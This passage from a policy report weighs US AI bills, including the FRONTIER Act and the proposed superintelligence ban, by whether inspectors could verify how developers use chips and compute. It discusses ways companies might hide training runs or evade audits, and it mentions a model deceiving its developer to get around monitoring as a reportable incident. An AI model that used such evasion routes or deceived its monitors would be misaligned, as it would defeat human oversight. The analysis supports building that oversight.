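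The bill had not moved past introduction in September (PolicyRisk, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*). It may do better in the next Congress, because Whitesides has since helped found a bipartisan caucus on AI safety (Representative George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to go further and make developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

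### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. It would add a whistleblower reward programme to U.S. export-control law. A person whose information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have 120 days to open a secure reporting website, and 60 days from each report to decide whether it was credible. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay.

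The programme should cost taxpayers little, because the fines would pay for the rewards and for investigating reports. BIS would cover the initial costs from its existing budget.

But the bill covers only export violations. An engineer in Texas who discovered a secret training run on lawfully bought chips would get neither a reward nor protection under it. Congress would have to make secret training illegal before it could reward people for reporting it. It could then extend this programme with a short amendment and use the same website and staff.

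Any extension should reconsider who qualifies for rewards. The bill generally excludes compliance staff and internal auditors, who are the employees most likely to notice that job logs don't match electricity costs. It makes exceptions, for example when 120 days have passed since they told the company, but a 10^26-operation run can finish in less time than that.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 43–1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House received the Senate's bill on 21 May and held it at the desk without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists three chip bills that leaders have cleared for the defence bill, and this bill is not among them.

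### Inspectors and contracts

Congress could also pay for more staff at BIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau. Thirty specialists at $300,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for an auditor, would cost $9 million, about 2% of that. They could build the chip registry that the Institute recommends, starting with chipmakers' customer records, and practise audits at companies that volunteer. Unless Congress reserves these posts for this work, the Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule would probably take up all the specialists' time.

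Federal agencies could also choose to buy AI services only from developers that keep job logs and let an auditor check their chip-hours. The nearest published proposal is the Institute's suggestion that CAISI sign contracts with frontier developers, which could include paying them to install verification technology. A contractor that knowingly lied to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, a much larger threat than the fines in the Defense Production Act.

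The condition would have to cover all the contractor's chips, because otherwise the company could secretly train a model on the ones not serving the government. But a developer with plenty of private customers might give up the contract to avoid such a broad audit. It would be easier to start with one contract for inference in the pilot data centre, at a price that covers the extra equipment.

### Could environmental reports supply a list of data centres?

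The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would make operators of large AI data centres report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year. The Act would cover any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for training or running AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would be public, except for confidential business information. Because reporting would be mandatory and enforced with penalties, the Act needs more political will than the other measures here.

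The threshold of 50 megawatts is close to the scale that matters for frontier training. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and the usual 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a site could do this:

50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 36,000 chips

10^26 ÷ (36,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.9 million seconds, or about 80 days

Inspectors could therefore use a site list to find where many of the largest runs could take place. But the list would miss the developer described earlier with 32,000 H100s, which needs only about 45 megawatts even if all its chips are in one building. That developer could also use four unconnected sites of about 11 megawatts each. Newer chips do more work per unit of energy, so the amount of training that fits below the threshold will grow.

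The reports would reveal much less about what happened inside each site. An annual electricity total can't show whether a site spent 80 days training a model or the whole year answering users, or which tenants rented the chips. A report could also arrive long after a training run had finished, because the EPA could impose a penalty only if the report was six months overdue.

Congress could make the reports more useful by requiring them to include the number and type of chips and the names of the largest users. That information should go confidentially to the Commerce Department, because the EPA has no obvious reason to hold it. But adding it would turn an environmental bill into one about AI training, and the bill could lose supporters who care only about electricity and water.

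The bill's main sponsors are Democrats, and neither chamber has voted on it. Broadband Breakfast expects the bill's shift to compulsory reporting to get serious consideration when Democrats take over the House in January. Rules about data centres' electricity costs have wider support. The House voted 417–3 in September for a bill on who pays for grid upgrades, although Senate Democrats blocked it. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on 3 December President Trump signed a permitting law under which regulators will require new data centres to plan how to pay for extra electricity demand or build their own supply. Those plans could help to locate new sites, but they need not include information about training.

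### The low-regret case

The Institute calls its recommendations "low-regret", meaning that they should be worthwhile even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. It sets five criteria:

1. The measure targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
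4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Research and test facilities do well on all five tests. They restrict nobody, and better ways to check chips would also help enforce export controls. They could also give governments more choices. The Institute argues that without better verification, an agreement to pace AI development might turn into a pause, because inspectors could not distinguish the dangerous work from the rest. Extra BIS staff and whistleblower rewards also pass the third test easily, because smuggling is already a problem.

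The voluntary measures do less well on the fourth criterion, because a cautious developer that accepted testing or a government contract would have to answer questions that a less cautious rival could avoid. Paying developers for the extra work would reduce this disadvantage, but companies would still differ in how much they disclosed. Data-centre reporting does poorly on the first criterion because it covers every large AI site, regardless of how its chips are used. The consortium could also fall short on the fifth if its largest members wrote standards that suited their own equipment.

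Some people favour light measures because they doubt that Congress could write good rules yet. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* acknowledges that the public now relies mostly on faith in AI companies, but opposes imposing safety standards for now because policymakers might design them badly. That is a fair reason to test sensors before requiring them, but a weaker argument against asking companies to keep job logs, as cloud providers already do.

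### Would small steps delay binding rules?

The opposing worry is that Congress would fund a test centre and consider the problem solved. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. A larger CAISI would have the same weakness, and companies could cite their cooperation with it to argue against stronger laws.

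Delay would be harmful if AI research speeds up as the July signatories expect. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the threat as urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. If preparation took three years, the largest training runs would by then use 64 times as much compute, at the growth rate given earlier.

It is hard to tell whether weak laws hold back stronger ones. A 2024 bill proposed voluntary reporting on AI's environmental effects, and its 2026 successor made the reports compulsory, so proposing the weaker version did not prevent the stronger one. But the 2024 bill never became law, so this case can't show what happens after Congress passes a weak measure.

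The best argument against waiting for the research comes from the Institute itself, which says that domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, by relying on the threat of legal action. The Institute also lists information that companies should share, but it recommends keeping disclosure voluntary, even for some of the most useful items. One of these is how companies divide their compute between training, other research and serving customers, which is close to what compute accounting needs.

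Congress could limit the delay by setting a deadline in the funding law. The law might give CAISI 18 months to publish which verification methods withstood attempts to cheat them and which failed. Work on a law requiring records and audits could continue in the meantime, since neither depends on the results.

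## What could Congress require of AI developers with moderate political will?

With moderate political will, Congress could put binding duties on AI developers without limiting what they train. The leading bill of this kind, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to admit outside auditors and fine those that refused. But it would not require anyone to check how much computing went into a model, even though that figure determines which companies the bill would cover.

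Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June. Saxena explains that a single bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it and put the safety rules in a separate bill.

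Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, but the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January. Public opinion favors the sponsors. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, and the third questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

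### Which developers would the bill cover?

The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The introduced text prints this as "10✖26", which literally means 260 and should be corrected.) The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the developer in the earlier example, who called its last 3 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning, would exceed the threshold.

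The definition has no allowance for minor changes, such as the 15% allowance that Pistillo and Villalobos propose. A small company that slightly adjusted someone else's published model might count as having made a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. It would have to report on the model and on any safety incidents, but it would not have to undergo the audits.

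It is also unclear whether the total includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which made up two-thirds of the run in an earlier example. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include them, but a company could argue that they are inference. The definition leaves out distillation, but Congress could borrow wording from the bill's section on emergency orders, which covers models trained largely on the outputs of a suspended model.

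A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to capable models trained with less compute.

Money then sorts the covered companies into tiers. Each tier also owes the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a covered model | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
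| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; have an annual audit; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

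A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a start-up that raised $10 billion and sold nothing would not qualify. It could train a very capable model and use it only to speed up its own research, without ever being audited.

A company could also do a lot of training without meeting the spending test. At an estimated $100 million per 10^26-operation run, it could complete nine runs in three years and still spend less than $1 billion. Congress could close both gaps by making spending alone sufficient and lowering the $1 billion threshold.

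Companies could also exploit the definition of an affiliate to stay in a lower tier. The bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, but it defines them as companies linked "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this definition omits subsidiaries that the parent controls directly, though that is presumably a mistake.

### Incidents, audits and fines

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe one had happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The list does not include a training run that a company conceals from its auditors.

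The annual audit for large developers checks whether the company followed its own risk plan. Any competent outsider without a financial interest in the company can do it. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the plan is good enough. The IVO's work includes models the company uses only internally. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the government within seven days.

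Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that kept its auditor out throughout a 90-day training run could owe $90 million. That is nearly the estimated cost of a 10^26-operation run and 40 times the maximum fine under the chemical weapons act. The fine for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, but a company hiding a covered model would probably violate other requirements too.

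The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would normally last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison. Officials could no longer use other laws to restrict a model on these grounds unless those laws expressly referred to this section.

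To verify compliance with an order to stop developing a model, officials would need to know whether the company's chips had stopped training it, and the bill gives them no way to find out.

### May an auditor check compute totals?

The FRONTIER Act mentions computing power only in the definition of covered models and the clause on updating the threshold. It does not require an auditor to add up a model's training operations or establish what a company's chips were doing. The IVO assesses the company's risk plan, its governance, and how it monitors and reduces risks.

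An auditor might still be allowed to see compute records, because very large developers must provide whatever information is "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. If a company's plan promised new safety tests each time training compute quadrupled, the auditor would need those records to check whether it had kept the promise. But the company could plausibly refuse to hand over its job logs if the plan never mentioned compute.

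An IVO could also choose to check developers' compute use. IVOs propose their own methods when they apply for a licence, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of any IVO that departs from its plan badly enough to impair its work. An IVO that included compute accounting in its plan would therefore have to do it. But developers pick their IVOs, and few would choose the most intrusive one.

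A better option is for the Under Secretary to require every IVO to make these checks, using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. A company could sue, arguing that counting operations is not part of an "assessment" as the bill defines it, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to defer to the agency. The agency could reply that an auditor can't judge the risks of a company's models without a complete list of them, and that a large block of unexplained chip-hours may have gone to a model missing from the list. That argument seems strong enough to justify checking chip-hour totals, but probably not requiring sensors or reruns.

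Even after a favourable ruling, auditors would arrive only once a company had acknowledged that it has a covered model. A company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations but privately recorded 9 × 10^25 would conclude that the law didn't apply to it, and nobody would check. Registration wouldn't help, because the form covers a company's names, offices, owners and contacts but not its chips or data centres. This gap matters most for newcomers, since OpenAI and Google are already known to train frontier models. For established companies, the bigger worry is an extra training run that they don't report.

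### Clauses that would add use verification

Congress could turn these audits into use verification by amending clauses the bill already has.

| Existing clause | Addition | What the auditor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Any company that owns or rents chips above a set total performance must register them, whether or not it admits to having a covered model | Compare the list with purchase records and cloud contracts |
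| Periodic reports | Chip-hours and operations for each large job, including attempts generated for reinforcement learning, and the name of any teacher model | Recalculate the totals from job logs |
| Definition of "assessment" | The accuracy of compute and workload reports | Account for the company's chip-hours and state how many remain unexplained |
| Access | Job logs, billing and power records, and permission to rerun samples on site; cloud companies must supply their records too | Pick jobs at random and test whether they were what the company reported |
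| Record-keeping | Job logs, for five years | Look back at finished runs |
| False statements | Compute reports | Send suspected false totals to the Under Secretary |

The bill regulates only developers, so the duty on cloud companies is necessary. Without it, a cloud company that trains no models of its own would not have to give the auditor any records, though it may hold the most reliable record of a training run on rented computers. The access clause must also let a company contest a demand before a judge without fines accumulating in the meantime. The case law on searches makes this advisable for the bill's existing audits too.

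The additions would demand a lot of the auditor, but not an absurd amount. Consider a company with 500,000 H100s and a report due every six months:

500,000 chips × 182 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.2 billion chip-hours

A hidden run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million of those chip-hours, or 3.2%. If the company had falsely recorded them as inference, an auditor who picked chip-hours at random and examined the job behind each one would need about 140 checks for a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. For a run a tenth of that size, the auditor would need about 1,450.

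If one person could complete a check in a day, six auditors could comfortably do 140 checks in half a year. For 1,450 checks, the company would need about 12 auditors, who would cost $3.6 million a year at the $300,000 each assumed earlier. These figures hold only if a check always exposes a false record. Today, auditors would mostly read code, question engineers and compare power records, so they would miss some false records and need to do more checks to compensate.

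If Congress would accept only one of these changes, it should amend the definition of "assessment". The companies in the top tier probably do most frontier training, and they would already have auditors on site. Registration should come next, because it would bring in companies that have never admitted to being covered.

### The two Senate alternatives

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package would give officials access to a model at least 21 days before its release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. It would set up an Energy Department testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and fines would start at $1 million a day.

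| | FRONTIER Act | Warner's package | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Private auditors, with oversight by Commerce | Federal officials | Energy Department |
| What they see | Records, staff and systems needed to assess risk | The model | The model's code and weights, on request |
| When | Throughout the year, for the largest developers | Shortly before release | Before release |
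| Is compute verified? | No, though an auditor might be allowed to check | No | No, though officials could ask how a model was trained |

Testing under both Senate proposals starts with a model that a company plans to release, so a company could avoid testing of its most capable model by keeping it for internal use. Warner introduced another bill in July that would make data centres disclose their energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those disclosures would have the same limits as the environmental reports discussed earlier.

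The Energy Department would have some advantages as an inspector. Its national laboratories run very large supercomputers, so it employs people who can read a job log, and it has long experience keeping secrets. With a model's code, data and weights, its staff could rerun part of the training, which is a stronger check than reading the company's records. But they would learn only about the model they were given. To discover a second one, they would need the chip register and chip-hour accounts that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

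### The bargain over state laws

The House bill has a political advantage over the others because it offers industry preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, in return. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the displaced laws would include California's AB 2013, on training data, and parts of a law on watermarking. Federal rules would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

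Two software trade associations supported the draft, but much of the left rejected it. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it could not even serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Hendrix. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also opposed it (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption provision to challenge state laws in court. These objections carried some weight because the Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from another bill.

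The July bill narrowed the ban to three subjects (risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports) but dropped the expiry date. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) still objects that preemption would begin immediately and be permanent, while the federal audits would take years to set up.

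The July wording is worse for compute verification than it looks, because it bars states from requiring outside verification of training activities that relate to catastrophic risk, or from making developers hand over technical materials for it. Congress would thus have stopped states from requiring developers to submit to most compute audits, without requiring any itself. A state could perhaps still make data-centre owners that do not develop models register their chips.

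It is also unclear which existing state laws would survive, because the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". Judges used to presume that state law survived when Congress's intention was unclear, but the Congressional Research Service notes that since 2016 the Supreme Court has not applied that presumption to statutes with an express preemption clause. California therefore could not assume that a court would protect SB 53.

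On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with a new approach to preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the wording of the test for whether a state law is more protective was still unsettled.

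If Congress set only a minimum standard, states could require compute audits before it does. California might be interested, because on 18 November it published recommendations for AI safety laws that include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Utah might be too, since a Republican bill there this year used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

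The change gives industry much less of what it wanted, because a floor lets 50 states add to the federal rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so the president might veto a bill with a floor.

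Privacy advocates prefer a federal floor but see problems in it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose federal law required a report every six months from an auditor the company chose, and a state required one every year from an auditor the state chose. The state's auditor would be more independent but would report less often, and a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

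Compute accounting is one subject where industry has a strong case for a single standard. A developer's chips are spread across several states and countries, and an auditor needs one total. If two states counted operations differently, the same run could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other. A sensible compromise would be to make federal counting methods binding in every state and let states go further on everything else. But states should give up the power to set their own counting methods only if the federal law requires someone to do the counting.

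### Private auditors or public inspectors?

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private auditors are more agile than a federal regulator. A company may also find it easier to show confidential code to a contractor bound by a non-disclosure agreement than to a government official. But under the bill, developers would choose and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind the state bill, said at the December panel that his colleagues were struggling with the same problem.

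The FRONTIER Act has some useful safeguards. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for a more favorable draft first. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check the findings. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVO market is independent and competitive.

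But the bill also gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would enter the market without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but with immunity this broad, the main risk to a careless auditor would be losing its licence.

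Private auditors might not start as soon as their supporters suggest, either. Suppose the president signed the bill on 30 June 2027. The licensing rules would be due that December. If the first suitable IVO got its licence six months later, very large developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. If the trend described earlier continued, the largest training runs would by then use 32 times as much compute as when the bill became law. The simpler annual audits, which need no licence, would begin by mid-2028.

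A public inspectorate would have to hire people and earn companies' trust, and CAISI, with about $15 million this year, is not equipped to do that now. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to MeriTalk. However, checking compute takes far fewer people than judging whether a model is safe. At 12 inspectors per company, six companies with 500,000 chips each would need 72 inspectors, at a total cost of about $22 million a year. Many of them could be ordinary data-centre engineers and accountants.

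Dividing the work would therefore make sense. Private IVOs could assess companies' risk plans, where methods are changing quickly and experts disagree. Public inspectors could check the chip-hours, or at least repeat a sample of the private checks. If Congress preferred private firms for both, the Under Secretary should assign those firms to companies and collect the fees for their work. The bill already provides for a registration fee, which Congress could extend to cover this.

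### Cost and confidential data

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it concerns the burden of many different state laws, not the cost of an audit.

The audit would be cheap for the companies it covers. A very large developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so 12 auditors would add about 0.1%. Engineers' time, secure rooms and any sensors would add to the bill, but even a total of ten times the auditors' cost would be only about 1% of that spending. Most smaller firms, Schruers's main concern, would fall outside the law.

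Schruers's better point is that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about that, but they should disagree much less about how many chip-hours a job used. Adding compute to the audit would give it at least one measurement that a standards body could specify and another auditor could repeat.

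Companies also reasonably worry about leaks, because each additional person with access to a model's weights could steal them or be targeted by thieves. But the bill already entitles an IVO to unredacted records and access to systems where it needs them. Checking compute requires less sensitive material, mostly logs and billing records, and the auditor can examine any code on the company's premises. The bill lets companies impose reasonable security rules on IVOs and forbid the annual auditors from copying or removing documents.

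A chip register would have to stay confidential too. The bill exempts IVO reports and their supporting materials from public-records requests, but not registration statements. Congress should extend the exemption to those statements before asking companies to list their chips.

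## What would a law that limits or pauses training need?

A law that limits or pauses training would require inspectors to show that certain training did not happen. This is harder than the work of auditors under the FRONTIER Act, who would mostly check a developer's account of training it was allowed to do, because a company that breaks the limit will try to leave no record. Such laws also need strong political will. The bill that goes furthest would pause advanced training altogether, while two others would freeze the construction of data centres and require the ability to shut models down.

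### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced this bill (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence: a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and a system that can devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

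A temporary pause would apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and the same as the EU's. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the total includes both integer and floating-point operations, and the head of a new department would adjust the threshold every year. Counting both is sensible because otherwise a developer could do some of the arithmetic in integers and leave it out of the total.

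During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Data centres could therefore keep running models for users, and inspectors would have to find any forbidden training amid the permitted inference.

The forbidden work could be very small. At the usual assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, a company with 500,000 of them could complete a 10^25 run in about 14 hours. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, 1% is 10^23 operations:

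10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 69,000 chip-hours

Compute accounting can't enforce a ban on fine-tuning jobs so small that the whole fleet could finish one in eight minutes. An auditor who picked chip-hours at random from a six-month record would need to check about 145,000 of them for a 99% chance of finding such a job, compared with 140 for a training run of 10^26 operations.

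Inspectors could also enforce part of the ban by recording a hash of every covered model when the pause begins. If the model that customers use later has a different hash, someone has changed it. This would work well for models on sale, but a company could still fine-tune a hidden copy for its own research. Congress might do better to ban only fine-tuning above a stated amount of compute, and rely on hashes and whistleblowers for the rest.

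### Who would enforce the pause?

Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the department would be incomplete throughout the pause, Congress would need to name an existing agency to enforce the law. BIS is the obvious candidate, since it already has inspectors and knows the chip trade, but it would need more staff and money on the first day.

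This arrangement also makes the length of the pause unpredictable. The department would have cabinet rank, so the Senate would normally have to confirm its head, and a fight over the nominee or the budget could prolong the pause by months. A president who disliked the pause might rush out weak rules to end it. It would be better to end the pause once inspectors had registered the largest clusters and completed a first round of audits.

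Once running, the department could monitor advanced development, inspect powerful models before release, and order dangerous systems off the internet, according to Tom's Guide. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar add that it would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their lifecycle. Officials could use these powers only on systems they knew existed. The summary does not mention a chip register, job logs or audits of compute, which officials would need to discover an undeclared system.

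To enforce the ban on superintelligence, officials would have to test models, because the number of operations used in training can't show that a model outperforms people. Sanders and Casar's summary uses a wider definition that includes systems someone could easily modify to reach human performance, and testing for that means fine-tuning the model. The pause would need an exception for official tests, because inspectors who fine-tuned a model would otherwise break the law.

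Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit assets and lose their authorisation to operate. The Standard also mentions a possible ten-year ban from the AI industry.

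Prison terms would make executives take the law seriously, but criminal charges need stronger proof than fines do. Unexplained chip-hours might support a civil fine without proving that a particular executive recklessly allowed a training run. Signed declarations and preserved job logs would come much closer to proving that, so a law with prison terms needs the record-keeping duties even more than the FRONTIER Act does.

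After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. This charter would be a licence, so the bill would need the safeguards against prior restraint described earlier.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. After reintroducing it in January, the sponsors would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has resisted much milder rules.

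### A freeze on construction

Sanders had already proposed a limit that is easier to see from outside. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the powerful racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Connected sites under common control count as one.

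The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly ended it. The list includes federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a local veto over new data centres.

Verifying a construction freeze is relatively simple, since a large building site is hard to hide and needs permits and a grid connection. Upgrades are harder to detect, because a company could double its capacity in the same building, with about the same amount of electricity, by replacing its chips with ones twice as fast. Inspectors would need a list of chips by type and serial number to detect the change.

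The bill would give the Energy Department a good start on this by letting it issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. However, the quarterly reports the bill requires would cover water, noise, wages, emissions and much else, but not the number of chips or what they compute. The bill also sets no fines for building in violation of the moratorium, though the department could make future permits depend on compliance, which is the closest the bill comes to a penalty.

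The freeze would not stop training at existing sites. The company in Texas with 100,000 H100s could still finish a 10^26 run every month. If it now uses a quarter of its chips for training, it could quadruple its training compute by moving the rest from customers to training. At the recent growth rate, that is a year's growth without any new buildings. A freeze would eventually slow the industry, but how much would depend on how companies divide their chips between training and customers, which only use verification can establish.

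Owners of half-finished buildings might ask for compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that bans on building around Lake Tahoe totaling 32 months were not automatically a taking of property. Courts would weigh the length and effect of an AI moratorium in the same way, and an open-ended one would be harder to defend.

### A switch that inspectors can test

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to shut models down. This is more a safety measure than a limit on training, since a company could comply and still train as much as it liked until someone shut its models down.

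An inspector could test a shutdown switch with a drill. If the company shuts down a whole cluster, a power meter will show the drop within seconds. Shutting down one model while others keep running on the same chips is harder to confirm, because new jobs may use the power it frees. The inspector would need the scheduling log and a list of every place that held a copy of the model. The drill would neither shut down nor detect a copy on an unregistered cluster.

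| Bill | What it limits | What it still needs to verify chip use |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training, changing and deploying advanced systems | An interim enforcer, a chip register, job logs and audits of inference |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New and upgraded data centres | Chip inventories, workload reports and penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing until someone orders a shutdown | A register of model copies, regular drills and checks that the model does not restart elsewhere |

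### Four ways to slow training

A law could limit training in several ways without fully pausing it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that responded to the July letter, proposed four options in August. It suggested starting with the simplest and moving to better but harder ones, adopting only one of the middle two.

| Option | What someone must verify | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
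| Temporary pause | Every working chip is serving outside customers; the rest are idle | Embedded auditors |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% (for example) serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Embedded auditors, with government tests of capabilities |
| Limit on models used for AI research | AI systems that help with research finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who can see how staff use the models |
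| Risk cap | The company's activities stay below a set risk of catastrophe | Several independent risk assessors |

The group describes the pause as a minimum outside-customer share of 100%. Companies could keep earning money, so this would cost much less than switching everything off. But they could stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. An auditor would have to confirm both that the chips were doing inference and that the answers went to real customers, since the company might be using inference to generate data for its next model.

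Minimum shares would let some training continue. With 500,000 H100s and the example figures, a company would reserve 350,000 chips for customers and 125,000 for safety research, and could use the last 25,000 as it pleased:

10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

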